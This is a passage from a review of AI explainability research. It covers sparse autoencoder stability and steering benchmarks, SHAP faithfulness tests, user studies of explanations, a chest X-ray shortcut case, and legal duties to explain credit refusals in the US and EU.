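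Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. The region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's. Two unrelated regions of that size would overlap a good deal, so overlap alone is weak evidence. Better evidence is that a classifier they trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well on other runs.

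They then built a more stable SAE by pooling distinct features from several runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and training the result briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Other remedies constrain training itself. Archetypal SAEs build every direction from averages of real activations, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the SAE's weights. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the directions are meaningful, because a method could return the same arbitrary directions every time.

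### SAEs against simpler tools

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, on subjects from grammar to front-page headlines, and trained both kinds of probe using Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset they chose the probe that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. An SAE probe was best on validation data for 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help when there was little training data or the classes were unbalanced. SAE probes did worse than activation probes when some labels were wrong, and often when the prompts were changed.

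An earlier report had found a small advantage for SAE probes that combine features from every token. Kantamneni and colleagues also found at first that such probes beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets, but the share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way of combining tokens.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

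| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The concepts were names of SAE features, which should favour SAEs if the names are right but penalizes them if not. Wu and colleagues accept that poor names explain part of the result. Choosing features with labelled examples fixed detection but did not improve steering.

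In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named features using posts from Stack Exchange, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it, dropped features with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, steering with these features scored close to the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Skipping the filter for direct effect on the output made only a modest difference.

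This is good evidence that bad names had made SAEs look worse than they are. It is weaker evidence about how SAEs compare with LoRA, because LoRA's score comes from a different list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new list, so the tags were probably easier. The procedure also picks concepts that the SAE represents well, while users usually already have a concept in mind. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage" and recommend SAEs for research rather than products.

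SAEs have had some practical successes. Kantamneni and colleagues list three from 2024, in which researchers used SAEs to find and remove bias in a classifier, to identify undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data were scarce. Each is a single case, and the quality of the comparisons varied. Kantamneni and colleagues add their own example, in which an SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels of CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. When they checked 1,000 sentences against a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the labels appeared to be wrong. An ordinary probe led to the same discovery, but the SAE feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

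Extracting concepts without labels seems most promising for finding problems nobody was looking for, because training a probe requires someone to suspect a concept and label examples of it. Most of the comparisons above start from a known concept, so they don't measure this advantage.

### Attribution over 116 SAE features

Once an SAE has split an activation into features, SHAP or Integrated Gradients can score them as if they were inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such scores predict the effects of interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features and a dataset of film reviews:

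1. Train a linear probe to predict from the SAE features whether a review is positive. It was right 76% of the time.
2. Keep the 116 features that have a nonzero weight in the probe and are active in at least 5% of reviews.
3. Compute each feature's SHAP score, averaged over 2,000 other reviews.
4. Steer each feature at the last token, and measure the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

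They repeated the analysis with a small nonlinear probe. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effects, and asterisks mark those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, nonlinear probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, nonlinear probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |

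SHAP gave a weak indication of which features matter but none of the direction of their effects, while the probe's weights gave a weak indication of direction but none of importance. For the nonlinear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed much better with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects of steering, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

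In the linear case, average SHAP scores can fail to predict the direction of an ablation's effect because of how they are calculated. A feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the scored reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both groups are random samples of the same dataset, so the difference is mostly chance, and a negative difference gives the score the opposite sign to the weight. Scores for individual reviews don't have this problem. Among active features, they predicted the direction of the effect better than the averages did, but the correlation was still only 0.14.

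The scores also explain the probe, while the steering acts on GPT-2. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review without affecting how GPT-2 chooses between two particular words. Some of the gap may therefore arise because the scores and the steering concern different models, rather than from a fault in SHAP. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated it with random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction.

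### Are concepts directions at all?

SAEs, TCAV and most steering methods treat a concept as one direction. *AxBench* gives a looser form of the linear representation hypothesis behind these methods, in which concepts correspond to linear subspaces that could have two or more dimensions.

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle. An SAE can reconstruct them exactly with seven directions, one for each day. It can also do so with four directions, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, and these axes can be rotated to any angle in the plane. Which solution a training run finds may therefore depend on its random initialization. Bhalla and colleagues (2026), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that this is why we should expect SAEs trained with different seeds to learn different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial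 data, where the SAEs recovered the right subspace each time but not the individual directions within it.

Some researchers reject even the looser form as a general rule. Paulo and Belrose cite evidence from Engels and colleagues that some features are irreducibly nonlinear, and suggest that each SAE may "linearize" them differently. In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed representing a concept as a region of activation space with a curved boundary, which a nonlinear probe can learn.

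Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the success of their steering shows how far linear methods can go. Steering does show that a push along one direction can produce a concept. But it would also work on the days of the week, which lie on a circle. A push towards Monday would produce Monday, even though representing all the days takes a plane. The evidence supports the claim that many concepts have a usable direction, but doesn't settle whether all of them do.

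A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't show by itself whether a concept occupies a single direction or a larger subspace, because it returns directions whatever the shape of the data. If many concepts do occupy planes or larger subspaces, researchers should name, steer and erase groups of related SAE features instead of single ones.

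## Use by practitioners, auditors and regulators

Concept-based methods are the most common topic in recent explainability papers, but people who apply explanation tools mostly use feature attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explainability method. Of these, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. Their most common aims were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust (20 people each), followed by debugging (18). Only three mentioned complying with regulations.

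Most of the 34 respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (18) or because it was popular (16). Ten cited rigorous research supporting the method. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. Still, 26 (76.5%) found the methods at least moderately helpful. People who can't check an explanation cannot easily judge whether it helped, and Moshkovitz and colleagues add that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

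### The case for definitions before methods

Of the 617 conference papers that the same researchers classified, 77% introduced new methods and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should have agreed on what explanation methods are for before developing them. They want researchers to state who needs an explanation and why, which properties it must have, how to test for those properties, and what someone should do with the result. For example, a saliency map of a mammogram may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist has already found. The map is faithful, but it doesn't help the radiologist make a diagnosis or decide what to do next. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask for a pause in developing methods, and their criticism does not apply to research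 that studies model internals for its own sake.

They consider three objections. One is that many current methods are so flawed that theory built on them would be wasted. They answer that the foundations they mean are goals and tests that future methods could also use. Another is that quick experiments can help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They accept this but consider neglecting theory short-sighted. The third is that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy rising on shared benchmarks, while explainability researchers have no comparable measure of progress. This reply is convincing, because existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

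Some good applications may not appear in conference papers. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls helping to organise a 2023 workshop on practical uses and being surprised that it received so few papers on applications. One standout paper used explanations to improve solar cell manufacturing.

### Whether explanations help people

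Researchers usually assume that a more faithful explanation gives people a better understanding of the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this on 200 people with a task in which intuition was no help. Participants saw irregular curves, each with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added at a random position. A heatmap highlighted part of each curve, and participants predicted which class "the AI" would choose.

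The study used no real AI. Each curve's class was determined by an added peak or valley, so the researchers knew the correct explanation and could shift the heatmap partly off target. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Share of the highlighted region that was correct | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
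|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants' accuracy fell significantly when heatmap correctness dropped from 85% to 70%, and hardly at all below that. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. A small gain on a faithfulness benchmark may therefore make no difference to users, especially if the explanations are poor to begin with. Even with fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation works.

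Earlier studies compared real attribution methods on photographs. Baer and colleagues report that one of these studies, by Colin and colleagues, found no clear link between correctness scores and how well people predicted the model's behavior. The methods also differed in how cluttered their maps looked, which may have hidden a link. In the 2022 experiment with dog-breed classifiers, explanations also gave people little help in finding a model's faults.

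Studies of whether explanations improve decisions give mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved up to 16 visual logic puzzles each. They answered alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose after the answer but not after the explanation, while confidence rose only after the explanation. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small gain in accuracy from the explanation, but raising people's confidence without improving their accuracy is a risk when the AI is wrong.

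*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations in simulated parole decisions. People were about 60% accurate overall whether they decided alone, with an AI, or with an AI and fairness explanations. But the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% for people alone to 53% with the AI and 63% with the explanations. The explanations also narrowed the gaps between races and between sexes in accuracy and false positives. Overall accuracy did not improve, so something must have offset the better denials, such as worse decisions to grant parole.

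Language models can also be trained to give explanations that improve people's decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tried to tell AI-generated text from human writing, with or without a language model's explanation. They were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone. Five ordinary kinds of explanation helped them recognise human writing, but none raised accuracy on AI-generated text above 50%. Explanations from a model trained on records of human decisions raised accuracy on AI-generated text to 60.8% and overall accuracy to 63.8%.

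These explanations were written text rather than attributions, and leading to better decisions doesn't make them faithful. The same experiment gives a reason not to replace human participants with language models. A model used in place of a participant scored 76.4% with explanations that left people scoring near chance.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides one of the clearest successes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes work from 2021 by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the markers that radiographers use to show left and right.

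DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on the left–right marker. Swapping the marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so traces of the source predicted the diagnosis. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

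Saliency maps worked here partly because the shortcut was in the images, and because the researchers knew what radiologists look for and where the images had come from. The researchers used the maps to decide what to test, then got their evidence from the swap. Repairing such a network takes further work, such as choosing training images so that their source no longer predicts the diagnosis. The researchers who used a sparse autoencoder in 2024 did make a repair, removing a classifier's bias.

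### From the model to the world

Scientists also explain accurate models to learn about what the models predict, such as a disease or an earthquake. Oh and Jin argue that this inference from model to world fails even if the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful to it, because neither property shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes.

They develop the argument through three cases. The X-ray networks are the easiest, because data from other hospitals exposed the shortcut.

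In the second case, the shortcut holds in every population anyone can test. For instance, sick patients might always lie on the table in a different position from healthy ones, so a network that reads position would pass every check. Collecting data from more patients doesn't help. Someone has to separate the disease from the position, for example by altering an image to add the disease without changing the position, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way.

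A faithful score can mislead in this situation, as in the smoke detector example. Suppose the danger of fire is min(1, 3·x₂), which depends only on the second detector's reading, and both detectors always give the same reading. The small network, min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂), then predicts the danger perfectly. Integrated Gradients correctly gives x₁ a third of the credit for the network's output at (1, 1), although x₁ doesn't affect the danger.

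The third case involves no shortcut. Two models can give the correct output for every possible input but compute it differently, so at most one of them matches how the world produces that output. Both models can have perfectly faithful explanations, so a scientist who has the right model believes something true only by luck.

One reply is to restrict training to models with the right causal structure. Oh and Jin answer that the structure would then come from the scientist's assumptions, not from the explanation. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided other theory or experiments support them.

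The argument shows that a faithful explanation can't be treated as proof about the world, but how often such explanations lead toward correct conclusions about it is an empirical question. Cickovic and Serafino's simulations suggest that this depends heavily on whether the features are correlated.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since 1976, a lender that refuses credit in the United States has had to give the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In effect, the law requires faithfulness. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can choose its own method of selecting the reasons.

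The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. The duty remains, although the bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025 and in 2026 removed from Regulation B a test for discrimination based on a policy's effects.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later filed a patent application:

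1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's among the factors.
4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

The reasons in the notice can depend on the reference profile. The bank's researchers illustrated the method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. An applicant's income could then count against them even if it was high enough for approval. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the decision boundary, because the notice should explain why the applicant wasn't approved. One of the regulator's examples also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

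Factors that act together are harder to handle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
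| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt them to check that record.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Leave-one-out likewise gives both of the small network's inputs a score of 0. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open, but they think a lender that uses Shapley shares should have to justify them by the purposes of the notice, which are to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications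 or correct errors. Retraining the model can also change which of two correlated factors ranks higher, and so which reason the applicant receives.

### The right to explanation in the European Union

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that, under the General Data Protection Regulation, the company must explain the assessment by describing the procedure and principles it actually applied (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The description must let the customer understand which personal data the company used and how.

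Giving customers the algorithm isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. SHAP scores wouldn't provide this, because they can't reliably show how the output responds to a change in the input. A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

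A second right comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the trade association Leaseurope, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

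It is less clear when people can use this right, which was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, explains that the 2026 amendments delay the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems like these. Duties that the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates. Article 86 is outside the delayed sections, so it seems to apply already, but those sections include the rules that define a high-risk system. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a rejected applicant has a firmer basis in the data protection ruling.

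### Using interpretable models instead

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models simple enough for a person to follow. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

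The first argument applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. A counterfactual explanation makes only one claim about the model, which can be exactly right. But credit scoring shows the appeal of Rudin's position. Lenders have long used scorecards, in which each factor adds or subtracts points independently. In such a model, a factor's Shapley share equals the effect of correcting it alone, so there are no joint effects to dispute and only the choice of reference is left to settle.

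In a 2026 paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but say that language models have no known interpretable form.

The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that is designed to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 sanity checks of saliency maps. They built a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. They also added a layer between the transformer and the output layer so that each logit is an exact sum of contributions, many of them from named concepts. Amplifying or suppressing a concept therefore changes the output directly. Because the model was trained on text with masked tokens, masking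 a word doesn't create an off-distribution input.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap combines the effect of making the model interpretable with the effect of less training. To separate the two, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made performance slightly worse, but this effect didn't grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved.

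This is good evidence that a language model can include an interpretable layer with modest trade-offs. However, part of each prediction still passes through unnamed components. The layer shows which concepts contributed to a word, but not how the transformer below it detected those concepts. The company also chose its own measures of interpretability, and eight billion parameters is small for a language model today.

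In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that experts instead verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. They cite a review of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which gave people only shallow explanations. They accept that explanation tools can be useful for debugging.

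Verification would have caught the X-ray shortcut only if it had used images from other hospitals, because the networks did well on held-out images from the original sources. The saliency maps gave a reason to look further. A rejected borrower also wouldn't learn from certification why the lender said no, and the law requires that explanation whether or not the model is accurate.
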